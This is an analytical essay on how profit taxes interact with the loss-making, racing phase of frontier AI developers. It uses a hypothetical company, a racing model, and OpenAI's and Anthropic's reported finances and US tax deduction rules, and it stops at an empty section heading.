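# Why taxes on realized profits miss the loss-making phase of frontier AI racing

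## What racing and profit taxes are, and two readings of the claim

Companies pay corporate income tax on their profits, and several frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, have so far had little or no profit to tax. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; Elon Musk's xAI and Google compete with them. The simple claim is that a tax on realized profit raises nothing from a developer that has none, even though that developer is already making the decisions that make up the race with its rivals. The race may be over before the first tax bill arrives, in which case a government that hoped to slow it with a profit tax will have achieved nothing.

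A developer has to decide how large to make its next training run (the long computation that produces a new model). It has to reserve compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them), often under multiyear contracts. It also decides when to release a model, how long its staff may look for dangerous behavior first, and whether a bad result is reason enough to hold the model back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on developers' choices about safeguards, testing and holding models back.

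Racing means spending more, or releasing sooner, than a developer would if its rivals were not doing the same, including when this reduces safety work. Heavy spending alone is not racing, since a developer with no rivals might also spend heavily. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the effect of racing with a model of a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs that each choose their own pace get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule set to maximize their joint payoff. These are scenario figures, which Gan did not estimate from any company's behavior. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy find a similar pattern in another model, in which each firm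 puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and a smaller share into safety, as more firms enter.

### An invented company over six years

A profit tax is a tax on a company's taxable income, which is what remains after the deductions that tax law allows. The term covers the ordinary corporate income tax, which the US federal government charges at 21 percent, and any surtax on very high profits. Taxable income can differ a good deal from the profit in a company's published accounts. For example, Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* reports that American pre-tax corporate earnings grew by 30 percent in a year while taxes on corporate profits collapsed, partly because recent changes let firms write off more of their investment.

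For three years, a hypothetical developer called Alder spends more on running its business than it earns, and then it turns profitable. At the start of year 4, it pays $60 million for servers that will last three years. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Costs in the accounts | Operating result | Result for tax | Old losses deducted | Taxable income | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
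| 1 | 10 | 60 | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | −80 | −80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 190 | −70 | −70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 250 | 230 | +20 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 450 | 300 | +150 | +170 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | 400 | +300 | +320 | 50 | 270 | 56.7 |

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before financing items and tax. Alder has an operating loss in each of its first three years, even though its revenue grows twelvefold between year 1 and year 3. Fast sales growth is a poor indicator of when a company will start to owe tax.

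In year 4, Alder's accounts show a profit of 20 because they spread the cost of the servers over their three years of use, at 20 a year. On its tax return, Alder deducts the whole 60 at once and reports a loss of 20. American law allows this treatment, which is known as expensing. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) gives the example of a business that buys a $500,000 machine and deducts the full price in the year of purchase, even if it pays off the loan over a decade.

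By the end of year 4 Alder has built up 220 of tax losses, which it may set against later income. It uses 170 of them to wipe out its income in year 5. The last 50 come off in year 6, leaving taxable income of 270 and a first tax bill of $56.7 million. (The example lets Alder use its old losses without limit. US law caps the deduction in any one year, so a real company in this position would probably owe a little in year 5.)

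Alder's loss-making phase therefore lasts five years, if the phase means the period in which a developer has no taxable income after deductions. Its accounts show losses in only three of those years. The deductions postpone the tax to the final year but don't eliminate it, since Alder's operating results and taxable income both total 270 over the six years.

Alder runs short of cash by 200 over its first three years, and by another 20 in year 4, when it pays for the servers. It raises the 220 by selling new shares, which is called equity finance. Unlike a lender, who expects repayment on a schedule, a buyer of new shares gets part of the company and a claim on any profit it makes later. Frontier developers raise very large sums this way. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* puts the proceeds of Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, at about $81 billion.

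### The cash reading and the incentive reading

The claim that profit taxes miss the loss-making phase can mean two things. On the cash reading, the government collects no profit tax from a developer during that phase. On the incentive reading, the tax does not change the developer's decisions during that phase.

The cash reading is close to true by definition, so the question is which companies it covers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, applies it to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, writing that they "are not profitable" and so pay no federal corporate income tax. This slightly overstates the case for Anthropic, which had two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. But a profitable quarter need not produce a tax bill, as Alder's fourth and fifth years show, so Ramzanali may still be right that Anthropic pays no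 tax. The cash reading does not cover Google or Meta, which build frontier models inside companies with large profits. Ramzanali cites low but positive effective federal tax rates for both, 7.9 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 3.6 percent for Meta.

The incentive reading follows from the cash reading only if managers and investors care just about the tax a company pays now, and there is no good reason to assume that. People easily move from one reading to the other without this assumption being stated.

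Suppose that in Alder's second year the government announces that the tax rate will double, from 21 to 42 percent, starting in year 6. Alder still pays no tax in years 2 to 5, but its bill in year 6 doubles to $113.4 million. If it then goes on earning $300 million a year, with no old losses left to deduct, its shareholders will keep $174 million a year instead of $237 million, or about 27 percent less. An investor considering new shares in year 2 would be paying for a share of those later profits, so she may offer less. Alder's managers then have to give up more of the company to raise the same money, raise less and sign a smaller compute contract, or put off a training run. Any of these would change the race in a year when the tax raised nothing.

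So the cash reading can be true while the incentive reading is false, but the incentive reading may still be true. Alder's investors may expect a later government to repeal the increase. Its managers may decide that the larger training run is still worth having at 174 a year, particularly if they think a rival will otherwise take the whole market. They may also want to win for reasons a profit tax doesn't affect, such as influence over how the technology develops. How strongly real developers respond is an empirical question, which we can't answer by calculating when a tax falls due.

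Gan's model is useful here because it strips out current income altogether. Revenue from customers does not enter the labs' payoffs. They care about what they will hold when the takeoff period ends, including a commercial prize that a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the danger of catastrophe by enough, and Gan calls the required cut the lab's hurdle. (He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period.) For a racing lab the hurdle is

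Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain at the end. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent a month. The contest for the prize supplies 7.5 points of that. If the prize did not depend on speed, the hurdle would drop to 0.75 percent and the takeoff period would stretch from 18 months to 55.

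Profit that nobody has earned yet can determine how fast labs race today, at least in theory. I would not rely on the 7.5 figure, since Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at a speed he had assumed beforehand. His model also has no tax in it. It shows how a claim on later profit could matter early, but whether a given tax would have that effect depends on how much of the prize it takes and what else the lab would keep.

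### Late collection as a merit and as a defect

The cash reading also appears in arguments unrelated to racing. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, a commentary in Fortune, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argue that AI does not justify special taxes. Both work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low rates and broad bases. They write that the soaring value of AI companies' shares "does not reflect taxable profits—yet". They expect the existing system to tax this value eventually, for instance when investors sell their shares and owe tax on the gain. The "yet" also bears on the incentive reading. If share prices have risen ahead of taxable profit, investors are already paying for profit they expect later, which gives them good reason to consider how it will be taxed.

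Supporters of windfall taxes see late collection as a merit. A windfall tax falls only on profit beyond what a company needed to make its investment worthwhile, so in principle it should leave useful investment alone. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that in theory it is most efficient to tax profits beyond those a firm can use to keep operating or reinvest in growth. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, agree that a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. But they are much less keen on the idea, because such windfalls are hard to capture and significant revenue may be years away. They would rather see governments tax capital income in general more effectively.

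The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, made a similar argument for a voluntary version. Under its proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would pledge to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. The pledge would cost little in expectation, since a company would owe nothing unless it earned a windfall. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) concedes that taxation might be better overall, but argues for the pledge because it requires persuading individual firms rather than a political majority.

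I think the argument from merit is weakest in its use of the word "true". A windfall in the strict sense is profit that nobody had to expect in order to invest. But a developer in a race may be spending as much as it does because it hopes for enormous profits if it wins, so a tax on those profits could change what it spends now.

For anyone who wants to slow the race, the same delay is a defect. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), which opposes such taxes, reports that some of the largest proponents of an AI tax hope it will slow development and give policymakers and workers time to adjust. A tax bill that arrives in Alder's sixth year won't slow development in its second, unless Alder slows down because it expects the bill. This is one reason to prefer a tax on compute, which a developer would owe while it is still making losses.

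*Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on the expectation of a future tax to deter developers. It aims to take much of the profit out of AI so that the field attracts less investment and developers compete less fiercely for market share, and it asks readers how feasible a tax of 80 percent or more on AI-generated profits would be. The post does not object that the tax would come late. It describes an earlier, milder proposal, a cap on AI profits above some high threshold, as minimally disruptive in the short run and still a deterrent to building very advanced AI. Both judgments can be right only if the cash reading is true and the incentive reading is false.

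Gordon and Patel argue that it is difficult for a tax on AI both to slow AI down and to raise revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. A profit tax on a company like Alder eases this conflict somewhat, because it can deter investment years before it raises revenue. Investors could hold back in year 2 because of a tax that the government collects in year 6. Some conflict remains, since a developer that spends less early on may have less profit to tax later.

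A claim on later profit can also change earlier behavior without making winning much less attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which the winner has promised to give a large part of its windfall to good causes. Losing is then less bad for the other firms, so they have less reason to cut corners on safety. When no clear leader has emerged, a suitable pledge can often remove the trade-off between society's expected safety and the firms' expected payoffs. Whether a tax would make losing less bad in the same way depends on what the government does with the money.

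## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, lose and raise

The cash reading applies to a developer only while it has no taxable income, so it matters how far OpenAI and Anthropic are from making a profit. In 2025, each lost more than $1.50 on operations for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. In October 2026 Anthropic published a registration statement, which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, and on November 2 it added its third-quarter results. OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the press. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives them in detail. The Financial Times independently verified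 the documents, and its figure for total spending, as reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), is the same. OpenAI's figures for 2026 come only from press reports based on documents it gave its investors and on unnamed sources.

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. F marks a figure from Anthropic's SEC filings, L a figure from leaked audited accounts, and R a figure from press reports, usually based on unnamed sources or investor documents. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others. A dash means that these sources contain no separate figure.

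| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating result | Result before share pay | Cash and short-term investments at the end | Capital raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 F | −8.06 F | – | 20.3 F | – |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.73 F* | −1.67 F* | −0.6 F* | – | – |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.56 F | +0.97 F | +2.2 F | 131.7 F | 65 R |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 16.96 F | −0.57 F | +2.5 F | 131.8 F | – |
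| Anthropic, November 2026 | – | – | – | – | 107.3 R |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 L | −20.92 L | – | about 40 R | – |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 R | −9.3 R | −7.0 R* | over 73 R | 122 R |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 R | −12.3 R | −10.1 R | – | – |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 R | −13.5 R* | −10.9 R | – | – |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | – | – | – | – | 11 R |

The table has a column for results before share pay because reports on OpenAI mix results with and without it. Both companies pay their staff partly in shares, and both often quote a result that leaves this cost out. (Anthropic's version also leaves out its non-cash charitable donations.) The widely quoted OpenAI losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third exclude share pay. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, puts share pay at $2.6 billion in the third quarter, which brings the full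 operating loss to about $13.5 billion. For the second quarter, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* gives a loss of $12.3 billion with share pay included. The Journal's own article, Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, puts the $10.9 billion beside Anthropic's loss of $567 million, which does include share pay. The gap is wider when OpenAI's loss also includes share pay, at about $13.5 billion against $567 million.

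### Anthropic close to break-even

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its operating loss widened from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, then shrank to about $1.3 billion in those nine months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) notes that the 2025 loss included $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit, the Bartz case.

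Anthropic's computing costs rose much more slowly than its sales. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That was $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, even though revenue rose by almost half. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports the company's explanation that customers wanted more computing than it had under contract. Anthropic therefore bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. It also booked a non-cash charge of $2 billion for a program that matches donations. Without that charge,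 the quarter would have shown a profit of about $1.4 billion.

So one item can determine whether Anthropic shows a profit or a loss. The filing shows an operating profit in only one quarter, not the two in a row that Karpf says the company had by September 2026. Karpf's statement would fit the results before share pay and donations, which were positive in both the second and third quarters.

### The $104 billion net loss

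The same filing reports a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, roughly 80 times the operating loss. A net loss includes financing items, and $94.3 billion of Anthropic's came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can later turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends Alder, the invented developer, $100 million on a note that will become 10 million shares, then worth $10 each. A year later the shares are worth $50 each. Alder now owes the investor shares worth $500 million, so its accounts show a debt of $500 million and a loss of $400 million. When the note turns into shares, the debt disappears from the books. Alder's other shareholders lose value, because the investor gets shares worth far more than it lent. But Alder has as much money for chips and salaries as before, because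 it repays the note in shares instead of cash.

This is roughly what happened to Anthropic, which had raised billions from Amazon, Google and others in this form. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the charge at $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The charge grew because Anthropic's valuation grew. As Boran points out in *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*, this means the company's reported losses increase whenever investors value the company more highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes already converted for practical purposes.

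The revaluation and the operating loss together account for about $95.5 billion of the net loss. Press accounts of the filing don't explain the remaining $8.5 billion or so, which lies outside operations and was probably mostly non-cash. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, when most of the unexplained amount arose. The operating result is therefore a much better guide to Anthropic's business than the net loss, although neither is the figure on which it would owe tax.

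### OpenAI's losses and what they pay for

OpenAI's case is simpler because its operating losses are very large on any measure. In 2025 it took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, of which $19.18 billion went to research and development and $14.8 billion to everything else, including serving customers. Without the research spending, OpenAI would have lost less than $2 billion. Over half of the research spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes this most likely paid for training models.

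OpenAI again spent more than it earned in the first quarter of 2026. It took in $5.7 billion in revenue and spent $3.5 billion on costs of revenue (mainly running the models for customers) and $8.6 billion on research and development (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). Revenue minus costs of revenue was $2.2 billion, about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and development.

This research is relevant to the race because training new models is one of the main ways developers compete, but the accounts can't show how much of the research OpenAI would have done without rivals.

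Some reports put OpenAI's 2025 net loss at $38.5 billion and others at about $60 billion, but both figures come from the same accounts. The total net loss was $60.35 billion, of which $41.55 billion was again a change in the value of investors' rights, in the year that OpenAI became a for-profit company. The accounts attribute $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion of the total to "noncontrolling" interests, which are stakes in parts of the group held by someone other than the parent company. That leaves $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself. Zitron says the reason for the larger of these two adjustments is unclear. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion is more useful here than either net figure, and can be compared with Anthropic's $8.06 billion.

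From the start of 2024 to September 2026, OpenAI's operating losses totaled about $65 billion and Anthropic's about $12 billion. In 2025, both companies fit the premise that frontier developers make large losses, but OpenAI now fits it far better than Anthropic does.

### Where the money comes from

Investors have covered these losses many times over. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion six months later, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. Operations supplied only $3.9 billion of the increase, so the remaining $107 billion or so almost certainly came from investors and lenders. One funding round brought in $65 billion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*.

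By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, Mint reports, and it held an amount equal to 80 percent of that in cash and cash equivalents, not counting its other short-term investments. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its savings in half a year.

Anthropic then raised almost as much again. In November 2026 it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Six companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. The Tech Portal puts the total at $107.3 billion and the company's value at about $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued. Anthropic may have raised somewhat less than that total because, according to the Tribune's account of the filing, existing shareholders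 were also selling in the offering and would keep the proceeds from their shares.

OpenAI depends on its investors more immediately. Its cash burn, the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash income, was only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). That is far below the operating loss of $9.3 billion, partly because paying employees in shares uses no cash. But spending surged later in the year. CNA (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The roughly $40 billion it held at the end of 2025 would not have lasted through 2026.

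A $122 billion funding round in early 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, kept OpenAI going. The money doesn't seem to have arrived all at once, since OpenAI's cash and securities rose by only about $33 billion in the quarter that included the deal. In November it took in another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Sostav (2026) describes this as the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

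Investors who buy into OpenAI at a $1.25 trillion valuation pay about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, even though its losses exceed its revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect large profits later.

### When profit might arrive

Both companies have told investors when they expect to be profitable, but the forecasts have proved inaccurate. In late 2025, Anthropic projected internally that it would turn a profit in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It had its first quarter of operating profit in the spring of 2026. OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue, according to the same article.

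OpenAI now expects to break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026). This is another leaked internal forecast, and OpenAI's forecasts can change a lot within months. In June 2026, reports put its expected cash burn at $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. By December the forecasts were $45 billion and $40 billion. The two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI seems mainly to be spending the money sooner. It also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, and its cash burn forecast for that year presumably depends on this.

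Anthropic's early profit may not last either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "our losses will continue", although companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Buying short-term computing pushed the company into a loss in the third quarter, and it expects to buy more in the near term. Three days before the third-quarter figures came out, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, said that Anthropic could have one or two profitable quarters and then return to losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

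Nobody can predict with much confidence when either company will become steadily profitable. OpenAI is unlikely to do so before the end of the decade. Anthropic could do so in 2027, or its spending could push it back into losses.

### Spending already under contract

Neither company has waited for steady profits before committing to future spending. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and many of its contracts run much longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the amended filing puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Purchase commitments alone grew from $55 billion to about $314 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

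The near-term part looks manageable. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate ($68 billion) but only about half of the cash Anthropic held before its share sale. The strain comes later, because Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of the total before December 2030, an average of about $119 billion a year after the first 12 months. Revenue would have to grow by about three-quarters from the third-quarter rate just to cover these commitments to suppliers, which don't include staff pay.

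OpenAI's position is harder to assess because the figures are older and less official. At the end of 2025 it had told shareholders of about $665 billion in commitments to cloud providers through 2030, most of which did not appear on its balance sheet. Spread evenly over five years, this comes to $133 billion a year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was a tenth of that, and even its revenue forecast for 2027 is below that amount.

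The buyer can cancel some of these contracts. From 2027 on, Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. It also plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD, but the $895 billion in the filing excludes both deals because neither fixes a dollar amount. By contrast, a $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. Anthropic has to pay for contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the computing.

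If a government announces a profit tax in 2027, the announcement can't undo spending that Anthropic is already bound to make, however much its investors dislike the tax. But it could affect whether Anthropic keeps the SpaceX deal, how many of the extra chips it buys, and what it signs next.

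## How research, equipment and share pay postpone taxable profit

Anthropic could start earning a steady operating profit and still owe no profit tax for a year or more. Under American law, a company can deduct the cost of most research and equipment in the year it pays for them, even if the spending brings in revenue for years afterwards. It can also deduct the market value of the shares its staff receive. At a fast-growing developer, that value may be several times the cost shown in the company's accounts.

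### How an early deduction postpones tax

Alder, the hypothetical developer, deducted the full cost of its servers in year 4, so it had nothing left to deduct for them in years 5 and 6, when they were still earning revenue. This is deferred taxation, in which the deduction comes first and the tax is due later, when the income arrives.

The delay gets longer if a company keeps buying. Suppose a very profitable company buys $15 billion of equipment every year, and each purchase lasts five years. In the first year it deducts $15 billion on its tax return but only $3 billion in its accounts, so $12 billion of profit is not yet taxed. The gap is $9 billion in the second year and zero by the fifth, when the accounts deduct $3 billion for each of five years' purchases. By then the company has postponed tax on $30 billion, or $6.3 billion at the 21 percent rate. It won't have to pay that tax until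 its purchases shrink, and if they grow every year, the postponed amount grows too. Money Talks News' *Companies Earn More, Pay Less Tax* makes the same point about the AI boom, that the postponed tax comes due only if companies slow their spending.

The effect already shows in federal revenue. Corporate income tax receipts fell 16 percent, to about $382 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, even though profits rose. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, names spending on chips, data centers and power supplies as a big reason.

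### Research costs

Section 174A of the tax code, which Congress added in 2025, lets a company deduct domestic research costs in the year it pays or incurs them. The company can instead spread some of these costs over at least 60 months, according to the official text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §174A*. The rule covers tax years beginning after December 31, 2024, and Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) describes it as permanent. Software development counts as research under the rule, so most of the cost of building a new model should qualify. Running a finished model for customers is an ordinary business cost, which a company could always deduct immediately.

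From 2022 to 2024, companies had to deduct domestic research spending much more slowly. The older statute in CustomsMobile's *Amortization of research and experimental expenditures* required them to spread it over five years, starting from the middle of the year they spent it. A company that spent $100 million could deduct only $10 million in the first year, $20 million in each of the next four, and the last $10 million in the sixth.

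OpenAI's 2025 accounts give a rough idea of the difference. Under the old, slower rule, it could have deducted only about $1.9 billion of its $19.2 billion of 2025 research, which would have turned its $20.9 billion operating loss into a tax loss of about $3.7 billion. This estimate treats OpenAI as a single ordinary corporation doing all its research in the United States, and leaves out deductions still due on earlier research. OpenAI would have owed no tax under either rule, but a developer closer to break-even could easily have owed tax under the old rule while its accounts showed a loss.

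Companies must still deduct foreign research costs over 15 years, compared with the five years that used to apply to domestic research, according to Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025). A developer with a large laboratory in London may therefore have more taxable income than one with the same costs in San Francisco.

### Equipment, and who owns the chips

Companies can expense equipment under section 168(k), which the IRS (2026) describes as a permanent 100 percent first-year deduction for eligible property acquired after January 19, 2025. Servers and chips qualify, but the shell of a data center generally doesn't, because the deduction is mostly for property with a tax write-off period of 20 years or less. The company also has to put the equipment into service, so a deposit on chips that won't arrive for two years earns no deduction yet.

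The deduction for equipment goes to its owner, and frontier developers rent most of their computing. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. A developer that rents chips normally deducts the rent each year as it falls due, while the cloud supplier deducts the whole price of the chips at the start.

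Suppose a supplier buys $15 billion of chips and rents them to a developer for $4 billion a year over five years. In the first year, the supplier deducts the full $15 billion against $4 billion of rent. The remaining $11 billion reduces its taxable income from the rest of its business, saving it $2.3 billion in tax. In each of the next four years, the supplier owes tax on the whole $4 billion of rent because it has already deducted the cost of the chips.

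Suppliers with large profits elsewhere, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, benefit from the deduction immediately, while a loss-making developer that bought the same chips would only add to its losses. Common Dreams' *As Americans Struggled to Buy Basics, These 6 Companies Got $83 Billion* reports estimates of 2025 federal tax breaks of all kinds from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group: $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet and $17.4 billion for Amazon. Some of the tax savings may reach developers as lower computing prices if suppliers compete hard enough.

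Tax law treats whoever bears the risks and gets the benefits of ownership as the owner, even if the contract uses the word "lease". A developer that rents chips for their whole useful life, with an option to keep them for a token sum, may therefore count as the buyer and take the deduction itself.

### Shares that vest

AI developers pay their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest when the employee meets certain conditions. The employee owes income tax on the shares' market value when they receive them, and the company can generally deduct the same amount. Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, work similarly, except that the tax and the deduction usually come when the employee uses the option.

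The accounts treat share pay differently. They record what the award was worth when the company granted it, and they don't raise this cost if the share price later goes up. If Alder promises an engineer shares worth $1 million and they are worth $5 million when she receives them, Alder's accounts show a total cost of $1 million, but its tax return deducts $5 million. The other $4 million never becomes a cost in the accounts, in any year. So this part of the deduction reduces Alder's tax for good, whereas the equipment deduction only delays it. (If the share price falls, Alder deducts less than the cost in its accounts.)

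Facebook's stock market listing in 2012 is the best-known example. Before it, Facebook expected employees to use options on 187 million shares that year. McIntyre (2012) estimated in *Putting a Face(book) on the Corporate Stock Option Tax Loophole* that the resulting deductions would total $7.5 billion and save the company $3 billion in federal and state tax. Facebook told investors that the deduction would exceed its other US taxable income and lead to a refund of tax from the previous two years. Citizens for Tax Justice, which had published McIntyre's paper, reported that Facebook raised its estimate as the expected share price rose that spring.

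Facebook earned a US pre-tax profit of $1,062 million in 2012 and reported income taxes of minus $429 million. Deductions for share pay saved it $1,033 million in tax that year, including a $451 million refund of taxes from earlier years, according to Seiler (2013). It carried forward another $2,170 million in tax savings to later years.

Business Insider's *Here's Why Facebook Is Getting A Refund On Its Income-Tax Bills* (2013) called the claim that Facebook paid no income tax accurate but "massively misleading", and gave the company's effective tax rate as 89 percent. That rate matches Facebook's accounts, which show a tax expense of $441 million on a worldwide pre-tax profit of $494 million. Accounting rules at the time kept much of the tax saving from a higher share price out of the reported tax expense, so Facebook could report a very high tax rate in the same year it got a refund.

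Business Insider makes a stronger point about the employees, who owed tax on the same shares that Facebook deducted. The top federal income tax rate on pay is now 37 percent, while a deduction saves a company at most 21 percent of the amount deducted. When a developer's shares vest, the government may well collect more from the staff than it gives up in profit tax. The cash reading covers only profit tax, and a developer can generate a lot of other tax revenue during its loss-making phase.

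The Facebook case needs two adjustments before it is much of a guide to Anthropic or OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held options on 120 million of the 187 million shares. A public company today generally can't deduct more than $1 million a year of pay, in cash or shares, for its chief executive or any of a few other top executives, so Facebook would lose most of that deduction. Congress has also stopped most companies from using a new loss to reclaim tax from earlier years.

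Even so, Anthropic's listing probably brought it a large deduction. Most of its restricted stock units required both several years of service and a public listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If the listing had happened on June 30, 2026, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense immediately and another $23.7 billion over the next few years. These amounts are based on the shares' value when Anthropic granted them, but the deduction depends on their value when employees receive them. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. If shares recorded at $2.9 billion had been worth a third of that price when granted, they would bring a deduction of about $8.7 billion, enough to offset the profit from a very good quarter.

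### Losses that tax law ignores

Anthropic almost certainly can't deduct the largest loss in its accounts, which comes from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A company generally can't deduct an increase in the value of its obligations before it pays them, and it has no taxable gain or loss when it issues its own shares. Alder's $400 million loss on its note would therefore not appear on its tax return. A company usually can't deduct even the interest on a note that it will repay in its own shares. The same reasoning probably applies to the similar charge in OpenAI's 2025 accounts.

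Donations also bring little tax benefit to a company without taxable income. A corporation can deduct them only up to 10 percent of its taxable income, and since 2026 it can deduct only the part above 1 percent of that income. So Anthropic's $2 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for matching donations may bring no deduction that year, although a company can usually carry unused donations forward for five years.

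The $104 billion net loss in Anthropic's accounts may differ from the losses it can deduct from future profit. Its tax losses could be larger or smaller than its operating losses, depending mostly on its equipment and share pay, and only its tax returns would show the actual figure.

### An operating profit with no taxable income

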